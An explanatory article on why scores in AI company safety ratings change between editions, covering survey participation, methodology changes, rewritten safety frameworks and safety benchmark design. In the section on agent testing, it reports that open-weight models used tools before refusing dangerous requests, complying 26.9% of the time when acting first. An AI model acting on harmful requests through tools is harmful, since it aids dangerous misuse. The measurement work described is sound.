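Both moves are consistent with changes in whether the companies answered FLI's survey. xAI had answered it for every earlier edition but did not for July 2026, and its score fell. Meta did not answer in December 2025 but did in July, and its score rose. Both scores moved a lot in the domains where survey answers matter most.

The survey can affect a grade in two ways. One is that taking part is itself one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted all ten evenly, going from an A+ to an F on this indicator would lower a company's domain grade by 0.43 and its overall grade by about 0.07, much less than the 0.52 that xAI lost.

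The other route is probably more important. Three of the four Governance & Accountability indicators concern whistleblowing, as do 16 of the survey's questions, nearly half. In December 2025, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it told the panel in its survey answers who was responsible for handling reports, how independent the investigations were, and how it protected confidentiality and prevented retaliation. FLI's report that month gave Google DeepMind the highest assessment for governance quality based on its survey answers, although that company had no public policy either. If a company keeps its policy private and skips the survey, reviewers have very little to grade.

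FLI used to penalize companies explicitly for choosing not to engage with its survey. It says that in the first edition, these companies lost one grade step in the domain then called Transparency & Communication. FLI did not say how big a step was. If it meant going from a C to a C-, the penalty lowered the overall score by about 0.05, and if it meant a full letter, by about 0.17. OpenAI declined the survey that year. It answered comprehensively for the next edition, and its score rose from 1.32 to 2.10, though FLI had also overhauled its indicators in between.

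So the survey explanation is plausible. The trouble is that companies whose participation did not change moved in much the same way.

| Company | December 2025 survey | July 2026 survey | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Answered | No answer | −1.20 to −0.51 | −1.20 to −0.91 |
| Z.ai | Answered | Answered | −1.08 to −0.39 | −0.92 to −0.63 |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer | −1.14 to −0.45 | −1.04 to −0.75 |
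| Alibaba Cloud | No answer | No answer | −0.64 to −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.25 |
| Meta | No answer | Answered | +0.02 to +0.41 | +0.45 to +0.84 |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Answered | −0.10 to +0.19 | +0.42 to +0.71 |

Z.ai answered the survey both times and DeepSeek neither time, and both fell almost as far as xAI in these two domains, perhaps just as far in governance. Google DeepMind answered both times and gained about as much in Information Sharing as Meta did. Whatever changed those companies' scores could also have changed xAI's and Meta's. The survey may account for some of the remaining difference, but the ranges overlap so much that there may be no difference in governance.

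An earlier pair of editions, from July and December 2025, gives a further check, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started answering FLI's survey between them. Anthropic's Governance & Accountability grade fell from an A- to a B-, while its Information Sharing grade stayed at an A-. Google DeepMind rose from a D to a C- in governance and fell from a B to a C in Information Sharing. If starting to answer reliably raised these grades, at least one company should have risen in one domain without falling in the other, but neither did. The comparison is rough, because FLI moved lobbying from one domain to the other at the same time.

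FLI's lists of respondents are a more reliable record of survey participation than its publicity. Cumming's press release for the Winter 2025 edition said that five leading companies had "participated in the scorecard's survey for the first time". That can't be true of all five, since OpenAI and xAI had answered before. He most likely meant that it was the first time as many as five had taken part.

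Even a clear pattern among two companies would not prove that the survey caused their grades to change. Meta also rewrote its safety framework and ran more tests, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to AI risk after a leadership reshuffle. A company that is taking safety more seriously may also be more willing to fill in a survey, in which case the improvement led to the answers. The reverse may be true at xAI, where reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, since a company without one may have nobody to answer the questions.

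Readers also can't tell from the grades whether xAI's whistleblower protections got worse. The company may still have every protection it described to FLI in 2025. In its July discussion of whistleblowing policies, FLI names four companies that had published or shared details, and xAI is no longer among them.

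## Checking whether the scoring method changed

A developer's score can change even when its safety practices haven't, because the rater has changed how it scores. The rater may add or drop indicators, weight them differently, read different documents, or switch from points to percentages. Adding or dropping companies doesn't change any other company's score, but it can change the industry average, which headlines often report.

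Raters usually disclose these changes in their methodology sections, so the check is to open both editions and compare them.

### New indicators in the FLI index

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index had 42 indicators, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. Later editions had 33 in July 2025, 35 in December 2025 and 37 in July 2026. These totals can hide larger changes. The total rose by only two between the 2025 editions, but FLI expanded Information Sharing from six indicators to ten and cut one each from Current Harms and Governance & Accountability.

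For July 2026, FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two to Current Harms. Major Safety Incidents & Response covers publicly reported cases in which a company's products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. Military Use of AI covers what a company supplies to armed forces for uses such as targeting or surveillance, and the policies and safeguards that govern this work.

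Nobody outside the panel can recalculate the grades without the two new indicators, because reviewers set their own weights, but a rough estimate of their effect is possible. If reviewers had weighted all nine indicators equally, failed Meta on both new ones and changed nothing else, its December score of 1.33 in the domain would have dropped to 1.03. Meta's score there fell by at least 0.34, so the new indicators could explain most of the drop, but they would have lowered the company's overall score by only 0.05. They also didn't lower every company's grade in the domain. Anthropic's rose, even though the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements".

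The other five domains are a better comparison, because their indicators were the same in both editions. A company's average across those five is six times its overall score, minus its Current Harms score, all divided by five. For Anthropic in December 2025, that is (6 × 2.67 − 2.43) ÷ 5, or 2.72. For July 2026, it is between 2.59 and 2.65, because Current Harms has only a letter grade in that edition.

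| Company | Change in overall score | Change across the five unchanged domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | −0.12 to −0.07 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | −0.14 to −0.08 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.06 |
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.33 to +0.39 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | −0.24 to −0.19 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.49 to −0.43 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −0.65 to −0.51 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.52 to −0.47 |
| Average of the eight | −0.16 | −0.24 to −0.18 |

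The new indicators did not cause the general fall in scores. On average, the companies' scores fell slightly further in the domains where the indicators stayed the same.

The method did change in other ways besides the new reviewer on the panel. The Future of Life Institute revised two survey questions to ask about companies' financial, governance and commercial ties to their outside evaluators. It also added provisions from California, New York and Illinois legislation to the grading sheets, as context rather than as a rubric. Either change could have made reviewers stricter, particularly in Risk Assessment, where six of the eight companies got a lower grade than in December.

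FLI's July and December PDFs use the same grading scale. The scale may seem to have changed because FLI's web page for the July edition simplifies it, giving number values only for whole letters, while the July PDF also mentions plus and minus grades.

### Averages that include different companies

FLI has added one company in every edition since the first: DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. Each ranked last when it was added, so it lowered the average without pushing any existing company down the ranking.

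| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Average of all companies | Average without the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 1.25 | – |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 1.27 | 1.39 |

The fair comparison is between the last column and the average of all companies in the row above. The average for the eight developers in both of the latest editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral lowers the July average to 1.27 and makes the fall look about 70% larger. In the 2025 editions, the newcomers made an improvement look smaller.

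The number of failing companies can also change because different companies were graded. FLI gave no company an overall F in December 2025 and gave three in July 2026, but one of the three went to Mistral, which FLI didn't grade in December and which might well have failed then too.

### SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 ratings

SaferAI substantially changed how it rates companies between 2024 and 2025. In October 2024 it gave six companies scores out of five. TIME reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which counted as "moderate", and that xAI came last with 0. By 2025 SaferAI was scoring companies in percentages, based on 65 weighted criteria.

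SaferAI also changed the evidence it used. For the 2024 ratings it looked at all public documents, including system cards and research papers, but for the 2025 ratings it used only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, which could have given them an advantage. System cards vary in detail, even between models from the same company. Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, a search for unknown risks, in a 2022 paper. If the practice is missing from Anthropic's current framework, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it.

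SaferAI counted research output and model cards when it scored developers in 2024, but its later analysis, by Stelling and colleagues, left them out. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) nevertheless reported that SaferAI "ran the same analysis in October 2024" and that Meta had since overtaken Google DeepMind, which previously had twice Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, and they explain that other raters place Google DeepMind higher because they also count research output and model cards. Meta may have improved too, since its new framework had unusually explicit risk modelling, but nobody can say how much of the change in order came from the framework and how much from the narrower evidence.

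Any statement that a company scored "lower than in 2024" has the same problem. Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 and the 34% it received from Stelling and colleagues measure different things on different scales, so it is meaningless to convert the 2.2 to 44% and report a ten-point drop. xAI's rise from 0 to 16% is a little more informative. SaferAI could credit less evidence in 2025 and still gave the company a higher score, so the narrower scope can't explain the rise, though the new criteria might.

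SaferAI now keeps its method fixed so that it can track companies as they revise their frameworks. Its percentages from 2025 onwards should therefore be comparable.

### The Transparency Index's 17-point fall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025, the latest edition. Stanford HAI announced the latest results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

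The researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, but they changed how they collected the evidence. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Wan and colleagues think this change caused much of the rise in scores. The improvement was real in that the information became public, but the companies published it because the researchers asked for it. AI21 Labs gained 50 points that year, while OpenAI gained one.

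The 2025 edition was the first with new indicators. Of the 100, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing a model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point for information they lack if they name the supplier that has it.

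Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

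The average for companies scored in both years fell from 55.3 to 49.2, or about six points. The other eleven points of the reported fall came from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five that left had averaged about 63 the year before. Microsoft, one of the five, declined to take part.

It is unclear how much of the remaining six points comes from the new indicators. Wan and colleagues list changes in the indicators, companies, reporting methods and disclosures as possible causes, but they don't estimate the share of each. They do show that some companies actually became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

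Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. It lost the point for open weights because the researchers scored a closed model, Medium 3, instead of an open one as before. It also didn't submit a report in 2025, so the researchers compiled one for it, and the reports they compiled scored about half as much as the companies' own. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general, so that gap isn't purely an effect of the method. Anthropic didn't submit a report either and lost only five points, perhaps because its staff worked closely with the researchers on the draft.

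"On the decline" therefore fairly describes most of the nine companies, but 17 points is a poor measure of how far they declined. Readers should also check the base year of any change they quote. The paper says in one passage that Meta fell 23 points from 2024 to 2025, but it fell 29 points over that period, and 23 is its fall since 2023.

### How to make two editions comparable

In an invented example, a rater judges a developer called Larch on ten yes-or-no indicators. In 2025 Larch meets seven, for a score of 70%. For 2026 the rater drops four easy indicators, all of which Larch met, and adds four harder ones, of which Larch already meets one. Larch also starts a bug bounty that year, so it now meets four of the six remaining original indicators instead of three. It therefore meets five of the ten indicators in 2026, for a score of 50%.

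| | Old indicators | New indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 evidence | 70% | 40% |
| 2026 evidence | 80% | 50% |

Larch improved by ten points in either column because of the bug bounty. The new indicators lowered its score by 30 points, so a headline writer who compared 70% with 50% would wrongly report that Larch had become less safe.

The rater can find the 40% by scoring the old evidence with the new method. This works well for safety frameworks, because the rater can reread the old versions. It works less well for the Transparency Index, because companies answered different questions in 2024. For many of the new questions, the researchers would have to record a failure to disclose even though they never asked the company.

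To find the 80%, the rater scores the new evidence with both the old and new methods and publishes both results in an "overlap edition". This is the cleanest solution, but it takes the most work. For the 2025 Transparency Index, two people scored each of 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. Scoring the same 13 companies on the 91 old indicators that had changed would have added 1,183 more. A rater that can't do this for every company could do it for three or four, which would show roughly how much harder the new method is.

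The easiest check is to compare only the indicators that appear in both editions, which readers can do themselves if the rater publishes results for each indicator. On those indicators, Larch went from three out of six to four out of six. The Transparency Index has only nine shared indicators, so each is worth 11 percentage points and small changes mean little. Those nine may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones the researchers saw no need to update.

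### Why raters change their methods anyway

If a rater never changed its indicators, its scores would stay comparable over time but gradually stop measuring what matters. Stanford CRFM said in the first edition of its index that later editions would adjust the indicators as technology and policy changed. By 2025 the researchers wanted to ask about synthetic training data and the protocols that AI agents use, which the 2023 indicators did not cover properly.

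Companies can also learn to tailor their answers to a fixed list of criteria. IBM scored 95 in 2025, and almost all of its answers followed the format of the researchers' sample answers. That wasn't improper, since the samples were there to help, and IBM disclosed a great deal that others didn't. But if the list stayed the same for years, other companies could learn which phrases earn a point without telling the public much more. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that a company might make strong commitments in its safety framework mainly for its reputation.

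Scores are easier to compare across editions when the rater changes few things at once. FLI added two indicators to one domain in July 2026 and left the other five domains unchanged, which made the comparison above possible. Stanford's researchers changed 91 of their 100 indicators in one edition, which weakened their before-and-after comparison. FLI says it intends to broaden Current Harms again, after a reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Anyone comparing the next edition with this one will probably need to exclude that domain again.

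## Tracing a change to a rewritten safety policy

If the rater kept its method, the next possible cause is a change in the developer's safety framework. A company that rewrites its framework can gain or lose points even if its staff work exactly as before. SaferAI's ratings are the most sensitive to rewrites because they depend only on the framework's wording. FLI's index is partly affected, through its Safety Frameworks domain, whose four indicators FLI took from SaferAI.

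### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues sort their 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could come about. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results should trigger action. Risk treatment covers the protections, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

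Each criterion has a checklist, and the researchers give it one of seven scores. The table takes one criterion, external audit, through the scale.

| Score | What it means | Example for external audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned | No reference to outside review |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mention that they might involve outside experts |
| 25% | Partly addressed | Cohere refers to outside security testing and red-teaming |
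| 50% | Moderately addressed | OpenAI requires outside checks of its security controls, but no audit of whether it follows its framework |
| 75% | Well addressed | Anthropic commits to a roughly annual outside review, limited to whether it followed its procedures |
| 90% | Excellent | G42 commits to annual external audits and to seeking expert advice on its assessments |
| 100% | Highest possible standard | None |

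Giving "may" less credit than "will" accounts for much of the gap between 10% and 75% here. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.

An average criterion makes up 1/65 of a SaferAI total. If Anthropic's score for external audit fell from 75% to 10%, and that criterion had an average weight, its total would fall by one percentage point. So changing a single clause usually can't move the total far, however important the clause is.

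Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotes from the frameworks. A reader who doubts a score can therefore look up the clause behind it, which isn't possible with FLI's grades.

### What the twelve companies scored

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, so most of them could score much higher without devising new provisions. Even that company would fall well short of 100%, because SaferAI took its standards from industries that have had decades to develop them.

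Anthropic's lead came mostly from risk governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. OpenAI was ahead on risk identification and on risk analysis.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored best. Perhaps the leaders could learn from the others. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, the 54% is a little harder to achieve than it sounds.

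### Rewrites that changed a score

SaferAI cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of five after the company introduced version 2.0 of its safety policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that version to 15 October 2024. Both scores used the same scale, so the rewritten policy is a likely explanation for the drop.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and the final version that August. In between, it released Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber abilities, and the final version left those thresholds out. xAI also softened its promises. In the draft it committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version it only said that it might give vetted outsiders unredacted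 copies of its publications and might notify law enforcement.

These changes lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing. It scored 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve. Its overall score was 16%, only two points below the 18% SaferAI had given it earlier in 2025. Anthropic lost a point over the same period without changing its policy, which suggests that some of xAI's fall may have come from re-scoring. The total is a poor guide to the policy change, in which xAI dropped a limit about a month after releasing a model that exceeded it.

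Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It changed one danger threshold from AI that doubles the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress to AI that substantially accelerates progress over "historical rates". Instead of naming the three internal councils that would review its plans, it now referred to an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk the release would add to what competitors had already caused. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, though they accept that a company can simplify its public text while its internal practice gets stricter.

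Google DeepMind's current safety framework, version 3.1, dates from April 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits it with covering manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. But FLI's reviewers still couldn't tell who has the authority to stop a release, and the company's grade for Safety Frameworks fell from a C+ to a C. A rewrite can make a framework both broader and vaguer, and a single grade shows only the net result.

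OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. No company now scores above 10% on that criterion. The current version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to riskier releases by other companies. If it does, it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than those companies.

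Meta is the clearest case of a rewrite raising a grade. It published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, and its grade from FLI's reviewers in this domain rose from a D+ to a C-. The new framework sets numerical benchmark thresholds for some cyber risks and names the two executives who can approve a release. SaferAI had given Meta's earlier framework only 15% for governance. FLI's reviewers praised the "strong threat modeling" but complained that Meta had weakened its commitment to pause, disclosed no thresholds for chemical and biological risks, and given its board no power over releases.

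The phrase "Meta's new safety framework" is ambiguous, because the Future of Life Institute also used it in December 2025, four months before this document existed.

### Grades that moved without a rewrite

FLI lists the version and date of each framework in its grading sheets, so readers can check whether a company changed its framework after the cut-off for the December edition.

| Company | Document graded in July 2026 | New since 8 November 2025? | Safety Frameworks grade |
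|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Yes | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | No | C+ both times |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | C+ to C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) and Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Yes, the first | D+ to C- |
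| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No | D+ to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | – | F to D- |

xAI's score in this domain fell by at least 0.21, although its framework had been public for more than two months before the December cut-off. The reviewers may have become stricter, or the same text may have looked worse next to Meta's new one. Alibaba Cloud's grade rose although it has no framework at all, and the reviewers gave some credit for its dedicated safety team. A reader who saw only the grades would probably guess that both companies had rewritten something.

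The reviewers criticised OpenAI for rolling back commitments in its "updated" framework. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the update was already more than a year old, so it doesn't help explain a change since December.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then rules of the kind SaferAI looks for. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally if the required safeguards weren't ready. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first.

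Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from version 2.2 that already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new version, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might. Its writer accepts that people easily got the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

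Anthropic (2026) announced three additions:

- It now separates the protections it plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry.
- It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress.
- It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how its models' abilities, the threats they pose and its safeguards fit together. In certain circumstances outside experts must review the report.

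By version 3.2, the policy also included a check on the new flexibility. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to proceed in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. On biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials take so much time that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped they would when it wrote the original policy in 2023.

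The third reason was that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but argued that this would defeat their purpose.

The argument about security is reasonable for the highest levels, but it doesn't by itself justify going ahead without the safeguards. A pause commitment is meant for exactly those cases where a company can't make a model safe enough. To justify going ahead, Anthropic also needs the argument that pausing alone would achieve little while others carried on.

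FLI's reviewers did not accept this. One thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and several objected to rules that companies can apply less strictly when their competitors are not strict. The dates support only part of the first complaint. OpenAI added its clause about other companies' releases in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added its own before Anthropic published version 3.0, so Anthropic can't have prompted either clause, though it may have made such clauses more respectable.

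### Why FLI's grade for Anthropic still went up

Axios described the same index as evidence that the companies had weakened key safety commitments. But FLI raised Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade from a C+ to a B-, even though its report recommends that the company reverse the change on pausing.

The rise may have been as small as 0.05. One of the seven graders moving from a C+ to a B- would have been enough to produce it.

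The reviewers also had Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which was published in December 2025, after the cut-off for the Future of Life Institute's previous edition. Anthropic wrote it to meet new legal requirements, and the institute combined it with the Responsible Scaling Policy in one column of the grading sheet. The reviewers praised Anthropic's "definitions, thresholds, risk tiers, and threat modeling", and the risk tiers come from the compliance document. So does a numerical definition of large-scale harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which closely follows the wording of California's law. Some of the higher grade may therefore be credit for complying with regulation.

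At least one apparent improvement repeated an earlier promise. In its sheet, FLI calls the annual outside review of Anthropic's procedures "a positive change from previous commitments", but Stelling and colleagues had already given the company 75% for that promise in version 2.2. Reviewers who relied on the sheet could easily have rewarded Anthropic as if the promise were new.

The Risk Reports and the roadmap are real additions, and a reviewer could reasonably think they outweigh a pause commitment that had an exit anyway. The letter grade doesn't show how many reviewers thought so. The B- also covers more than version 3, so it is weak evidence that version 3 is stronger than version 2.2.

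FLI's grade also covers an old version of the policy, 3.2, dated 29 April. Anthropic's policy page (2026) shows an update on 26 May, so FLI may have been a version behind even at its 3 June cut-off. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July, the day after Axios reported the grades.

### How version 3 would fare under SaferAI's criteria

SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic predates version 3, but the published criteria give a rough idea of how the new text would score. Anthropic would probably lose credit on pausing. It might also lose some on risk tolerance, where Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors. It could gain on board oversight, where it scored only 25%, because the board must now approve some decisions. The Risk Reports would add only a little to its transparency score, which was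 already about 75%. Its score for external audit should stay the same.

Most of these changes would be worth a point or less, and they would partly cancel out, so the total could easily end up within a few points of 34%. Little would seem to have changed, even though Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise.

### Should a rater reward promises?

The case for scoring firm commitments is that outsiders can hold a company to them. For example, xAI's draft stated a limit, so people could say that Grok 4 had exceeded it. They could not have said this using the final version, which had no such limit.

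People relied on Anthropic's wording, or at least on how its staff described it. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company, and that they had encouraged him to hold it accountable on that basis.

Others think this kind of scoring punishes candour. GovAI, which analysed the new version, concluded that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Suppose two companies would both carry on if a competitor did, but one promises to pause anyway while the other admits it might not. SaferAI would score the first company higher until it had to act on its promise.

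The candour argument is right about what a score for commitments leaves out, but a company that withdraws a promise should still lose points, because outsiders can rely on less than before. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old score was too high and the lower one corrects it. The drop doesn't prove that the company became less careful when it changed the text.

Candour can also do harm if other companies copy only the weakened commitments. GovAI worries that they will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return, and thezvi asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

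Anthropic's alternative is to publish goals and report on them. On 8 July, it wrote in its roadmap's change log that its Advanced AI Framework had fulfilled its goal on policy proposals and that it would set a new one. It also reported doubts that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next year or two. Such reports are more informative than an untested promise. But Anthropic sets the goals, changes them and decides when it has met them, so the log needs an outside check. On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues let a company earn credit through third-party auditing even without a firm public commitment.

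### How to compare two versions of a policy

A reader with both texts can usually find the important changes in an hour or two.

1. Find the exact versions that the rater scored, and check that they differ. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months, while OpenAI's framework stayed the same between FLI's last two editions.
2. Match the passages by subject, because companies often reorder them. METR's list of elements that most safety policies share, such as the timing of evaluations, accountability and how the company updates the policy, provides ready-made headings.
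3. Compare the verbs, numbers, deadlines, named people or bodies, and references to competitors. Most of the weakening that Stelling and colleagues found at xAI and Google DeepMind was in these details.
4. Search the old version before calling a clause new, and the company's other documents before calling one deleted. The first search would have caught FLI's mistake about Anthropic's annual review.
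5. Read the company's reasons, then compare the date of the change with its model releases. A limit that disappears just after a model has exceeded it deserves more suspicion than one that disappears years before it could matter.
6. Check whether the score moved in the criterion or domain that covers the changed passages. If a company rewrote only its rules on audits and its score for risk identification fell, the rewrite probably wasn't the cause.

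## What a new model release does to test scores

A developer's scores can change when it releases a model, even if its policies stay the same. Testing firms usually add a new model within days or weeks, and FLI's index reflects it later through the benchmark results it uses. The score may change because the new model is safer or less safe than the last one, or because the filters, settings or test questions are different.

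### From answers to a score

Most outside testers work in roughly the same way:

1. They choose a set of requests, such as harmful ones the model ought to refuse.
2. They send the requests to the model, either through the developer's own service or by running a downloaded copy, and decide on settings such as whether the model can use tools.
3. They grade each answer, usually with another AI model as the judge.
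4. They average the grades into a percentage or an index.

Grading is harder than it looks when the model is an agent. Arena, a company that grew out of a Berkeley research project, published its first safety ranking of agents on 3 December. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet access. In 29.5% of cases the model used a tool before refusing, which a judge that read only the final message would have missed.

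Scores also depend on the test's settings. When Arena's models went straight to a tool, they complied 26.9% of the time, against 2.1% when they first replied in words. A model that is going to comply will naturally start by acting, so this gap doesn't prove that tools make a model less safe. But a test without tools can't detect a model complying by going straight to one.

Different tests can also share a name. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests. The *HarmBench* page in the Stanford AIMS lab's benchmark catalogue explains that the original version combines these requests with 16 attack methods. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses the same requests without the attacks, and a different judge. A model will probably look safer on the HELM version, so a developer that quoted the original for its old model and HELM for its new one could report an improvement even if the new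 model were no safer.

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a possible check for this. It analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and found that, for several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. The same method can detect when a developer has swapped the model behind its service. A rater could therefore rerun a short test every week and repeat the full one only when the answers changed.

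### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

The index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December combines five evaluations. Four are its own versions of public tests: FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety; CyberSecEval, which covers help with cyberattacks; OR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous; and Iris Safety. The firm wrote the fifth itself to test whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques.

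The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons and child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context.

The score is a weighted mean that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the exact weights. The example below uses two invented models and three possible sets of weights.

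| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Equal weights | Refusals count for 2/3 | Refusals count for 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 98% | 70% | 84.0 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| Lenient model | 88% | 95% | 91.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

The strict model comes first only if refusals count for more than about 71% (5/7) of the score. If a developer replaced the strict model with the lenient one, its score would go up under the second set of weights and down under the third. Whichever way the total moved, many readers would want to know that the new model fails to refuse 12% of harmful requests instead of 2%, so it is better to look at the two rates separately. A model that refused everything would also be useless, yet it would score 75 under the last set of weights.

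Other testers combine results more simply. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a Risk Index that is a plain average of six tests, with lower scores being safer. If a new model scored 12 points lower than its predecessor on one test and the same on the others, its Risk Index would be two points lower.

The choice of which harms to test can affect a safety score more than any weighting of them. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average score of 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Averages for individual models varied less, from 52.4% to 86.2%. Adding a privacy test to an index would probably lower almost every model's score, and the change might coincide with a new model's release.

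### With filters or without

Artificial Analysis tests closed models with their developers' filters and open-weight models without any, so only a closed model's score covers the whole product.

The index therefore allows a fair comparison between two closed models or between two open-weight models, and Artificial Analysis has a separate chart for open-weight models. When a closed model beats an open-weight one, the scores don't show how much of the lead comes from better training and how much from filters. A developer that switched from open to closed releases could gain points with the same model.

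The cloud company Ubicloud does the opposite in its own comparison. If the provider blocks a request before the model sees it, Ubicloud excludes it from the calculation and reports it separately.

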